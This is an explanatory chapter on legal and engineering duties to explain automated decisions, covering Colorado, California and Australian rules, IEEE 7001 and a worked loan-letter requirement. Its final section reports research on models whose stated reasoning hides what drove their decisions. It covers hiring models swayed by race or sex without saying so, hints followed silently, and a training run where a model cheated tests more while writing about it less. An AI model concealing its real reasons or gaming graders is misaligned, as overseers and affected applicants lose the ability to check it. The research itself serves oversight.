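The legislature left the details of the disclosure to the attorney general, who published draft rules on 11 August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have restored much of what the legislature had removed. Under this draft, the employer had to state the principal reasons specifically, and a reference to "internal standards or policies" was not enough. If a score was among the reasons, the employer had to disclose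 it and identify the data behind it. It also had to reveal any inference it had relied on and any factor that led to automatic rejection. Rosa's letter would have gained a paragraph:

> The principal reason for our decision is your score of 38 out of 100. The system based this score mainly on your employment history, from which it inferred that you have four months of supervisory experience. We automatically reject applicants who score below 60.

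Rosa could now see the mistake and send proof of the missing year. But even under this draft, "length of employment" counted as a specific reason, so an employer that treated the four months as a recorded fact rather than an inference could probably have left out the number.

Under the draft, an organisation would also break the law if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons. The CFPB had taken the same position on credit in its 2022 circular, which it later withdrew. An employer whose hiring tool could not supply reasons would have had to stop using it for decisions the act covers.

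Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, said the draft rules "go well beyond the statute". It has a point, since the act requires only a description of the decision and the system's role. In the department's favour, the legislature also wrote that people should receive "meaningful and understandable information" about these decisions and told the attorney general to clarify the details. Describing the system's role without explaining why it scored someone badly would do little to meet that aim.

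The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a comment period that ran until a public hearing on 26 October. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the department issued an interim draft on 6 October and adopted the rules on 19 November. Because the department revised the text during the rulemaking, the adopted duty to give reasons may differ from the August wording. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that xAI's pending lawsuit might delay the act itself.

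One adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, applies when an employer says that a human made the decision. It presumes that a score materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed the score "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time she had and whether she could disagree with the score. French courts, by contrast, have mostly treated a decision as human when an official took the final step.

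### Naming the data or giving the reason

Commenters on the rules disagreed about how specific a notice should be. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment in October, explains in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that "employment information" gives a rejected applicant nothing to investigate. In Thornhill's example, on which Rosa's case is modelled, an applicant has four months of recorded experience and the employer requires twelve. If she knows this, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew from her experience.

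A reason has to identify what counted against Rosa, but a category such as "employment history" only describes the system. Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a score from the employer's reasons for acting on it. The four months help explain why Rosa scored 38 points, but not why the employer set its minimum at 60.

Business groups wanted less detail. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for three changes that would affect Rosa:

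- Employers would disclose categories of data sources, such as "public records", without naming each data broker or school.
- They would disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score, which competitors or fraudsters might use to reconstruct the model.
- The act would not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by humans, such as a simple cut-off.

The worry about reconstruction is reasonable if someone collects thousands of scores, but one applicant's 38 points reveal very little. Tracing data through a chain of brokers is a more serious burden, and the interim draft gave companies only 15 days to list every third party that held relevant data. Crenshaw suggested naming only the direct supplier of the data, which would at least give an applicant somewhere to start. Under the third change, some applicants could receive no notice. If the employer's tool only checked for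 twelve months of experience, it could reject Rosa because of the same mistaken entry, and the act would not require the employer to send her a letter.

The Chamber also objected to the interim draft's presumption that the system had influenced an outcome if the outcome matched its output. Agreement doesn't prove influence, because a recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. But the employer, not the applicant, has the evidence of what the recruiter did, which is a good reason to make the employer produce it.

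SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the financial industry, proposed letting companies refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as rejections of job or credit card applications, if the notice clearly stated which criteria led to the denial. This suggests that at least part of the industry thinks companies can give specific reasons on a large scale. If Rosa's employer refused review under this proposal, she would learn about the missing year, but nobody would have to reconsider her application.

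Before the drafting began, the privacy group EPIC and two other groups asked for specific guidance on disclosing data and for risk assessments before companies use these systems. Consumer advocates thought the interim draft was too weak, and EPIC testified at the October hearing that many of the rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Business groups at the same hearing complained that the rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

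### California: a notice first and an explanation on request

California's rules come from its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and put more of the information before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's. A business must give the notice no later than when it collects the data it plans to process. Rosa would see something like this on the application form:

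> We use software to decide which applicants to reject at the first stage. It scores your employment history and qualifications, and that score is the only factor in the decision. No employee reviews these rejections. You may ask us how the software used your information and what result it produced about you. We will not retaliate against you for using your rights.

The notice must normally also offer a way to opt out of the automated decision and describe the alternative process. A business can instead let people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. But an employer need not offer either if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Rosa's employer would probably claim this exception. She could answer that the software doesn't work because it overlooked a year of her experience, but one error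 in one CV would be weak evidence.

After the rejection, Rosa could request an explanation. The employer would have to tell her the system's specific purpose, how it processed her information, what output it produced and how the employer used that output:

> We used the software to assess your ability to work as a shift manager. It compared the four months of supervising experience it found in your CV with the twelve we require, and gave you 38 points. We rejected you because your score was below 60.

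This answer would let her identify the error as easily as a letter under Colorado's August draft would. The regulations on automated decisions don't mention correction, but California's privacy law contains a general right to correct personal data. But if the hiring exception applies, the employer could correct the entry and let the rejection stand.

A notice given before the software is used lets Rosa adapt her CV, for example by describing the "team lead" job as supervision. But to learn why the employer rejected her, she has to remember weeks later that she has a right to ask. Colorado's letter arrives after the decision, when she has something to contest, and she doesn't have to request it. However, the act alone guarantees her less information about the decision.

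The California rules are also much narrower in scope, applying only when software replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the score, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently, the business does not have to give any of these notices. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California also exempts businesses below certain thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

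The agency's November 2024 draft also covered software that substantially helped a human to decide, for example by producing a score that the human used as a key factor. A recruiter's involvement would therefore not have removed an applicant's rights so easily. The agency dropped its coverage of such software and of insurance decisions, along with most rules on profiling for advertising. It also dropped a separate notice that would have reminded people of their right to an explanation after certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal or a loan refusal.

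The agency made these cuts in 2025 after business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the draft's scope and cost. It had estimated that the full package, which included cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The final definition is cheaper to comply with, partly because an employer can avoid the rules by giving a recruiter a real role in the decision. Applicants may benefit if the recruiter catches mistakes like the one in Rosa's file, but those she rejects have no right to see the software's output.

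### Australia: an entry in the privacy policy

Australia's new duty is in Australian Privacy Principle 1.7, which Parliament added to the Privacy Act in 2024. It applies when an organisation arranges for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The duty applies only if the program uses personal information and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

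Australia's notice requirement covers more systems than California's rules, because the program can be a simple formula and a human can make the final decision. Most businesses with annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

The organisation has to state three things in its privacy policy: the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they do a substantial part of the work. Rosa's employer could comply with this entry:

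> We use computer programs to assess job applications. The programs use applicants' contact details, employment history and qualifications. They reject some applicants without human involvement and rank others for our recruiters.

The employer wouldn't have to send this to Rosa, before or after rejecting her. If she found it on the website, she still wouldn't know whether a program or a recruiter had rejected her. The entry would contain no score, criterion or reason.

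Rosa could use it to decide what to ask for. Australians already have a right to see and correct the personal information an organisation holds about them, so she could request her file and might find the four months. The employer could refuse to release evaluative information from a commercially sensitive decision-making process, and might argue that this includes her score. Even if the employer corrected her record, Principle 1.7 would not require it to reconsider her application.

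The entries may be more useful to regulators, journalists and unions than to individuals, because these groups can compare privacy policies to see which employers automate rejections. In 2023, a government review of the Privacy Act proposed both the privacy policy entries and a right for individuals to request meaningful information about how an organisation makes substantially automated decisions. The 2024 amendments included the entries but not the right to request information.

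## Engineering standards: writing explainability as a testable requirement

An organisation that has to explain its automated decisions must give programmers requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do and how well. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard on writing requirements, each one should be unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, among other things. An unambiguous requirement allows only one interpretation. A feasible one can be met with the available time, money and technology, and a verifiable one comes with an objective test of whether the system meets it.

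"The website shall show the applicant her score within two seconds" has all three qualities, since a tester can open the page and time it. "The system shall be explainable" has none. One programmer might publish the model's weights, another add a chart of SHAP values, and a third write a help page, and each could claim to have met the requirement. Nobody could estimate the work or test the result, because it doesn't specify who has to understand what.

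### Explainable to whom, and about what

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem. A non-functional requirement concerns a quality of the software, such as its speed or security. Under the paper's definition, an explanation must make any representative of a target group understand a certain aspect of something in a given context. A representative has the background knowledge and abilities typical of the group. This makes testing possible because a bank can't try out a letter on every future applicant, but it can recruit people who resemble them. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares this definition with later ones.

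Chazette, Brunotte and Speith developed the idea further in *Exploring Explainability* (2021), which defines a system S as explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A and in a context C, if some explainer E gives A information that enables her to understand X. In Ana's case, S is the scoring program, X is why it refused her, A is Ana, C is her kitchen table with no adviser present, and E is the program that writes the bank's letters. Changing any of these can change whether the system is explainable. The same scoring program may be explainable to the bank's risk analyst with respect to its weights but not to Ana with respect to her refusal.

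The explainer can be separate from the system it explains. Leue and colleagues include this separation in their own definition and allow the two to operate at different times and places. For example, if a phone operator's app has to explain a credit bureau's score, the engineers need a way to get the relevant information from the bureau to the operator.

Definitions also differ in how much understanding they require. Leue and colleagues require only that an explanation contribute to understanding, because people often need several exchanges before something is clear. That is realistic, but a tester could hardly ever fail a letter on this basis, since almost any true sentence contributes a little. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) is stricter, defining a model as explainable only if someone can represent it accurately, in language the audience understands, and in a way that achieves the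 explanation's purpose.

### The levels of IEEE 7001

In March 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard with testable levels of transparency. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), the standard covers physical machines such as care robots and software such as chatbots. In the standard, "transparency" includes explanations of particular decisions. The information must be truthful, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the person who receives it.

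Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft and the thinking behind it. It divides people into five groups, because a user and an accident investigator need different information:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why.
- The wider public needs to recognise that it is dealing with a machine and to know what data the machine collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system.
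- Accident investigators need a record of what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need all of this, plus evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table gives the levels for users as *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reports them, with an invented example of what Ana's bank could provide at each level.

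| Level | What the standard demands for users | What Ana's bank could provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | A bare refusal |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios | A web page on the four factors, with sample applicants |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator in which she scores invented applicants |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A button that shows why the bank refused her |
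| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | A field where she can enter lower card balances and see the result |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to her needs and context | An assistant that answers follow-up questions at her level of knowledge |

The scale for accident investigators covers records. In the draft's version for robots, level 1 requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, and level 2 requires a time-stamped log of its inputs, commands and movements. At level 3 the log must follow an existing standard and include the main decisions, at level 4 it must include the reasons for them, and at level 5 investigators must also get tools for reading it. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains the need for such logs by citing crashes of driverless cars, after which onboard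 recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. A bank that kept a comparable log would have Ana's data and its reasons for refusing her on file if she complained a year later.

To assess a system, an assessor checks which of the properties it demonstrably has for each group, citing evidence for each property. Winfield and colleagues apply this method to an invented robot teddy bear with cameras and a chatbot. It reaches level 2 for users because parents get a manual and an interactive online guide, and level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it is activated. Companies can also use the levels to set targets before they build a system. In another invented case, a maker of hospital cleaning robots sets a target level for each group and records why it doesn't need the higher levels for users and investigators.

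A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Ana's bank could therefore comply by publishing a web page about its four factors. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without giving further detail is misleading, and they want companies to state the level for every group. The levels a system should reach depend on the harm it could do, which the company has to judge in a separate ethical risk assessment.

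*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers built features for a human-like robot by following the standard's specifications for users and bystanders. The robot gave people more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. This is some evidence that designers can work from the standard, though a service robot is very different from a program that refuses loans.

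### What designers and researchers criticise

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build such systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee saw one of the standard's first three user levels and a scenario from its appendices, about either video moderation or credit scoring. Four interviewees found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and the rest rejected it. In the credit scenario, all of them considered the level they saw incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation.

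Several interviewees objected that the levels were too vague to test. One engineer said he couldn't answer yes or no to whether he had provided "accessible information", because he didn't know who the users were or what they needed to know. He also pointed out that someone with three or four true reasons for refusing a loan could comply with the text and still choose the most offensive one. Another interviewee said the text lacked advice on what a refused applicant should do next.

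That last complaint is partly about the scenario. The standard recommends only levels 1 to 3 for loan applicants. Level 4, which it leaves out, is the closest to the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores. An applicant who could enter different card balances would get some of the advice the interviewee wanted.

The levels aren't numbered in order of difficulty either. Half of those who rated level 2 found it difficult to provide, compared with about a third for level 3. The sample was small and mostly European, and the interviewees judged a sentence or two rather than the whole standard. But 18 of the 22 used no standards when designing what users see, so many designers may never read more than that.

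Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, make a more serious criticism. In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, the assessment checks whether doctors can ask "why?" and "what if?", but not whether the answers match the system's actual reasons. The definition of transparency requires truthful information, but a tester who checks only that the "why?" button works won't find out whether the explanations are true. Winikoff and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example. It gave many kinds of explanation for its travel tips, but they found no information on any steps taken to make those explanations reliable.

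Their alternative is a form that records how reliable a system's explanations are and why, which kinds of question the system can answer, and whether it states its confidence. So far only they have used the form. They also suggest testing faithfulness by looking for two cases that have different results, even though the explanation of one mentions only features that both share.

To pass this test, a letter must mention enough factors to guarantee a refusal, which in Ana's case means all four. Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her because of her card balances and her missed payment. Another applicant with the same balances, missed payment and short history, but an income of $60,000, scores 612 and gets the loan. The bank's explanation therefore fails the test, although American law would accept it as a statement of principal reasons.

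Winikoff and colleagues describe a looser check, much like the one Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed, in which the tester varies the stated reasons and watches the output. If the tester lowers Ana's card balances to the average of 35 per cent, she scores 597 and passes, so the balances count as a real reason. If the tester lengthens her credit history to the average of ten years, she scores 580 and still fails. A letter that gave only her short history as the reason would therefore fail even the looser check.

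### The ISO/IEC and European standards

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes methods for explaining AI systems and relates them to what different groups want from an explanation at each stage of a system's life. An engineer can use it to find a suitable method, but it is guidance and sets no scale of levels or pass mark. ISO/IEC 12792 complements it with a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system.

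The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards for the AI Act, including prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. These drafts matter more in law than IEEE 7001. Once the Commission officially recognises such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The presumption doesn't cover Article 86, so an employer could buy a hiring tool that meets every standard and still send Marek an inadequate explanation.

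*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) predicts that industry's influence in standards bodies will favour transparency that demonstrates compliance over transparency that helps the people affected. Companies may interpret the Act without a standard, but then they bear the risk of misreading it. The paper calls for more academics in standards bodies. It also recommends that assessors examine a system and its explanation tool as a single unit, and measure the tool's effects on people from the various groups. Testing the SHAP software alone, for instance, would not show how applicants interpret the letters.

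### Two papers from 2026 on writing the requirement

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a requirement about explanations well written. They collected 24 candidate qualities from eight publications and interviews with three developers, then merged or dropped three of the qualities. Twenty practitioners rated the remaining 21 and each chose the five they considered most important. The most common choices were correctness, unambiguity, completeness and clarity.

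The resulting guideline lists ten qualities for a requirement: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structure, singularity (one requirement per statement), objectivity, defined terms and completeness. Each comes with an instruction for the writer. Completeness, for example, means stating the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, while verifiability means giving measurable criteria such as times or percentages.

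Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of the guideline, although practitioners rated it highly, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement reflects what people need. The guideline also omits feasibility. A requirement could therefore satisfy all ten qualities and still specify the wrong explanation, or one that no engineer could produce.

Obaidi and colleagues built the guideline into a tool. A language model drafts a requirement from a user's complaint, the tool scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each quality, and the engineer revises it. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, but some of the saving may have come from practice, since everyone worked by hand first. Eighteen developers rated the two sets of requirements about equally.

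The complaints came from app reviews, where little is at stake, and the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind current ones. A better model would probably write better sentences, but the worst drafts lacked necessary information. One required explanations to make a maths app's interface "easier to understand", without specifying which parts confused people or how to tell whether the explanations had worked. The original review may not have included those details, and no model can reliably guess them.

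Leue and colleagues worked from the literature, without participants. They compared four definitions of an explanation, derived nine requirements for systems that explain themselves, and checked the requirements against two invented scenarios at a road junction. The requirements include that an explanation be understandable, correct, well timed and suitable in scope. They then made correctness part of the definition, so that an explanation is "provably correct information" that measurably helps a member of the target group to understand.

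Measuring understanding is a sensible requirement because testers can do it, but proof is harder. Leue and colleagues want engineers to derive explanations from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, but concede that models of the surroundings always simplify. Ana's bank could prove that its program subtracted 40 points for a missed payment, but no proof about the program would show that the payment was a stranger's.

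### From a legal phrase to a software requirement

Suppose Ana's bank also lends in the EU, where its software applies the same formula to incomes in euros and refuses applicants without human involvement. The GDPR entitles those applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court of Justice reads as an explanation they can use to contest the decision. An engineer has to turn this phrase into something programmers can build.

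*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) advises designers to begin with the people who need to understand the system, before they consider goals or technical methods. The engineer therefore starts with the addressee and, following Obaidi and colleagues, keeps each statement to one point. The right-hand column marks the choices she had to make.

| Part | Requirement | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The software shall address the explanation to the applicant. | 1. The applicant, not her adviser or the bank's complaints staff |
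| Trigger | The software shall send the explanation whenever it refuses an application without human review. | 2. Automatically, although the GDPR's right of access works on request |
| Time limit | The explanation shall leave the bank within 24 hours of the refusal. | 3. A day, when the law allows a month to answer a request |
| Content: data | The explanation shall list the value and source of all four inputs. | 4. Every input, not just the most important ones |
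| Content: result | The explanation shall state the applicant's score and the minimum score. | 5. Disclosure of the cut-off, which the bank might prefer to keep secret |
| Content: reasons | For each input, the explanation shall state the nearest value that would have led to approval, with the other inputs unchanged. | 6. Counterfactuals instead of a feature attribution, and one change at a time |
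| Form | The explanation shall have at most 200 words, in the language of the application. | 7. A short fixed text instead of an interactive page |

The software would then write to Ana:

> We refused your loan application automatically. You scored 552 points, and we require at least 590. We used the €30,000 income you gave on your form and the credit bureau's record of three years of credit history, card balances at 80 per cent of your limit and one missed payment. Any one of these would have been enough for approval: an income of €49,000, 12½ years of credit history, card balances at 42 per cent of your limit, or no missed payment.

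Ana can now see the payment that isn't hers, which a letter naming only her largest factor would have left out.

Drafting the letter also reveals a case the requirement doesn't cover. An applicant who is 100 points short and uses 80 per cent of her card limit can't reach the minimum by paying off her cards, because that would add only 80 points. The engineer has to decide whether the letter should omit her card balances or suggest a combination of changes (choice 8).

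The engineer still needs acceptance tests, which the software must pass before the bank uses it. The first checks faithfulness. A tester takes 1,000 past refusals and enters each value stated in the letters into the version of the model that made the decision. The model must approve the applicant every time, and must refuse again when the tester makes the value one step worse. Ana's letter passes on card balances, since 42 per cent gives exactly 590 points and 43 per cent gives 589. The engineer chose to require a perfect result (choice 9), which is reasonable for a short formula. With a complex model and an approximate method of explanation, she might have to accept 95 per cent.

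The second test checks whether people can use the letter. Fifty adults who have never worked in finance each read a letter to an invented applicant, along with a page describing her real finances. The letter contains one false entry, and at least 40 readers must find it and state what the bank should correct. The engineer chose the readers, the task and the pass mark (choices 10 to 12). Asking readers whether they found the letter clear would be easier to arrange but wouldn't show whether they could contest anything.

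Even with a numerical pass mark, an inadequate letter can pass by chance. If only 70 per cent of all applicants could find the error, the letter would still have about an 8 per cent chance of passing a test with 50 readers. Testing more readers would reduce that risk but cost more.

The engineer's last choice is when to repeat the tests (choice 13). *Bridging the Transparency Gap* asks whether a whole system needs recertification when a company updates one component. Even a small update can make a letter's advice wrong. If the bank raised its minimum score to 600, Ana would score 592 without the missed payment and still be refused, so the old advice would mislead her. The engineer has the software repeat the first test before every change to the formula or the minimum score, and brings back the 50 readers only when the letter's wording or layout changes.

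## Language models that state their own reasons

The engineer at Ana's bank had to specify every item in the refusal letter. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such a letter without anyone specifying the items. Given a CV and a job advert, it will decide whether to interview the applicant and write a fluent paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may cite real facts and still leave out what determined the decision.

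### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, then adjust it to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. This training favors sentences that are likely or highly rated, but neither stage ensures that a sentence beginning "We rejected him because" matches the calculation behind the rejection.

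Suppose a company uses a language model to screen a job applicant. If the model writes "No" and then gives its reasons, those reasons can't have influenced the decision, because the model wrote them to explain an answer it had already given.

Many companies therefore have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought, which the user may never see, followed by a short answer. Given an application x, the model draws its reasoning r from the distribution P(r | x) and then its decision y from P(y | x, r).

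The reasoning can now influence the decision. But x, which includes Peter's name, appears in both expressions. The name could affect the decision directly, or it could affect how the model describes his record, so that five years is "solid experience" for Petra and "only five years" for Peter. Either can happen without the model mentioning the name.

### The hiring experiments

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this happens. They changed the names on 111 real CVs from IT workers so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or a White applicant, or from a man or a woman. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with several that anyone can download, decided whom to interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings ranging from a brief legal reminder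 to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

In a bare prompt like those in earlier studies, the instruction almost eliminated the gaps. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these details, interview rates for otherwise identical applicants differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

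Written reasoning removed the racial gap only under some prompts. When the prompt included Meta's description of its culture, the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap if they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for mentions of race or sex, by keyword and with another language model, and found none.

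They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never acknowledged either. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size, because it would tip decisions about equally in both directions. Some of the 63 may still have been borderline cases that any small change would have tipped.

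Removing names from CVs would not solve the problem. When CVs had no names, models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks suspect that models are especially prone to inventing reasons when screening CVs, because almost any CV can support a plausible case for or against the candidate. On a hard problem, by contrast, a model may need to write out its steps to reach the answer. Their prompts typically lacked a detailed job description, and the models they tested are now more than a year old, so the gaps may differ in size in current hiring tools.

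They also found a way to reduce the gaps inside the model. They averaged its internal numbers for each of two groups, such as applicants with male and female names, and used the difference to find a direction u that tracks sex. During screening, they replaced each internal state v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If male names average 3 on this scale and female names 1, every applicant is moved to 2. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. An employer that rents a commercial model can't do this, because it has no access to the internal numbers. The method also only makes the decisions fairer, without making the stated reasons any more faithful.

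### Planting a hint

Nobody knows for certain what influenced a model's decision on one CV. Researchers get a cleaner test by supplying the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. The score is

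faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues established a way to test models' stated reasons by planting hints, and showed that models followed the hints without mentioning them (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily honest.

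Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable reasoning models, including several that were new at the start of 2026. Hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. It also varied with the type of hint. It was 79 per cent for a stolen answer key, but only 36 per cent for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before.

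These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test and 39 in Anthropic's. The difference is probably due in part to Young's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement. Grading the same texts a second way raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent, and one model's from 68 to 99. A regulator that set a minimum rate would therefore also have to prescribe the hints and the grading.

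For applicants, the location of the hint's acknowledgement matters most. By a rough keyword count, about 88 per cent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of their final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned it and none of the answers did. Peter would normally receive only the final answer, and the company or the model's developer would keep the more informative text. The gap might be smaller if the prompt asked for a full letter of reasons, since a multiple-choice answer doesn't need to include any.

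Planted hints may also exaggerate the problem. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and checked whether models argued for "yes" both times or "no" both times. The rate of such contradictions reached 13 per cent for some commercial models, but was only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. However, this test catches only models that contradict themselves, so it would miss one that always preferred Petra to Peter.

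Better models won't necessarily write more faithful reasons. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models which predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some common training methods make models better at controlling what they write in that reasoning. OpenAI's researchers conclude from these two imperfect proxies that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

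### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

A developer might try to improve the reasons a model gives by penalising bad ones in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did something like this by accident. In training, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Models sometimes find shortcuts, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one training run the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

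The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to further details from Google's safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent, so the model was apparently cheating more while writing about it less. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

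That comparison makes the penalty the likely cause, although the run was small and wasn't part of training any released model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A rule on reason-giving could have the same effect. Suppose a regulator fines companies whose rejection letters mention an applicant's age. A hiring-software company might respond by training its model until reviewers stop objecting to the letters. The model could satisfy the reviewers by ignoring age or just by not mentioning it, and they couldn't tell which from the letters alone. Often the second change is easier, because the model can keep using a factor that helps it predict whom employers will hire.

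The danger comes from using the stated reasons as a training target. An inspector can safely read them for evidence of bias, as long as nobody then trains the model to write more acceptable ones. If a model mentions age, its developer should find out how age affects the decisions, change that effect, and check the decisions again.

### What Baum and colleagues require

Baum and colleagues set a standard for reasons, and most of these texts would not meet it. They require an explanation to refer to the information that actually contributed to the system's output, "and not to confabulations". The explanation can leave out minor factors, but it must specify whether each piece of information it names counted for the result, counted against it, or modified another reason, and how strongly. A modifier can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason.

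They want explanations so that someone can be responsible for the decision. In their example, a personnel manager, Herbert, has the final say on whether April stays in the running. If the hiring system rejects her because she is a Black woman and Herbert has no way of knowing, he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. They argue that an explanation would help even if the system relied on indirect evidence of race, because Herbert might see that her university and postcode had counted against her, recognise the university as a historically Black college, and suspect discrimination.

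The alumni networks in Karvonen and Marks's study come close to this situation, and nothing in the written reasoning showed that race had mattered. Herbert would have been worse off with such an explanation than with none, because he would have believed he had checked the system's reasons.

Language models can easily produce the format that Baum and colleagues describe. Asked for a table of reasons with roles and strengths, a model will fill one in, and the result may look more rigorous than a paragraph without being more faithful. But the format does make the claims specific enough to test. Take their example in which April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Suppose a system scores candidates and recommends those with at least 60 points, and a tester enters four versions of April's file:

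| April's file | Score if the bribe only cancels the credit for Yale | Score if it also counts against her |
|---|---|---|
| Yale, no bribe | 70 | 70 |
| Yale, bribe | 50 | 40 |
| Another university, no bribe | 50 | 50 |
| Another university, but her mother tried to bribe Yale | 50 | 40 |

In both columns, April would have been recommended without the bribe. The last row shows which role the bribe played, because it has no credit for Yale that the bribe could cancel. If the model had written that the bribe only cancelled the credit for her degree and the score was 40, the explanation would be wrong.

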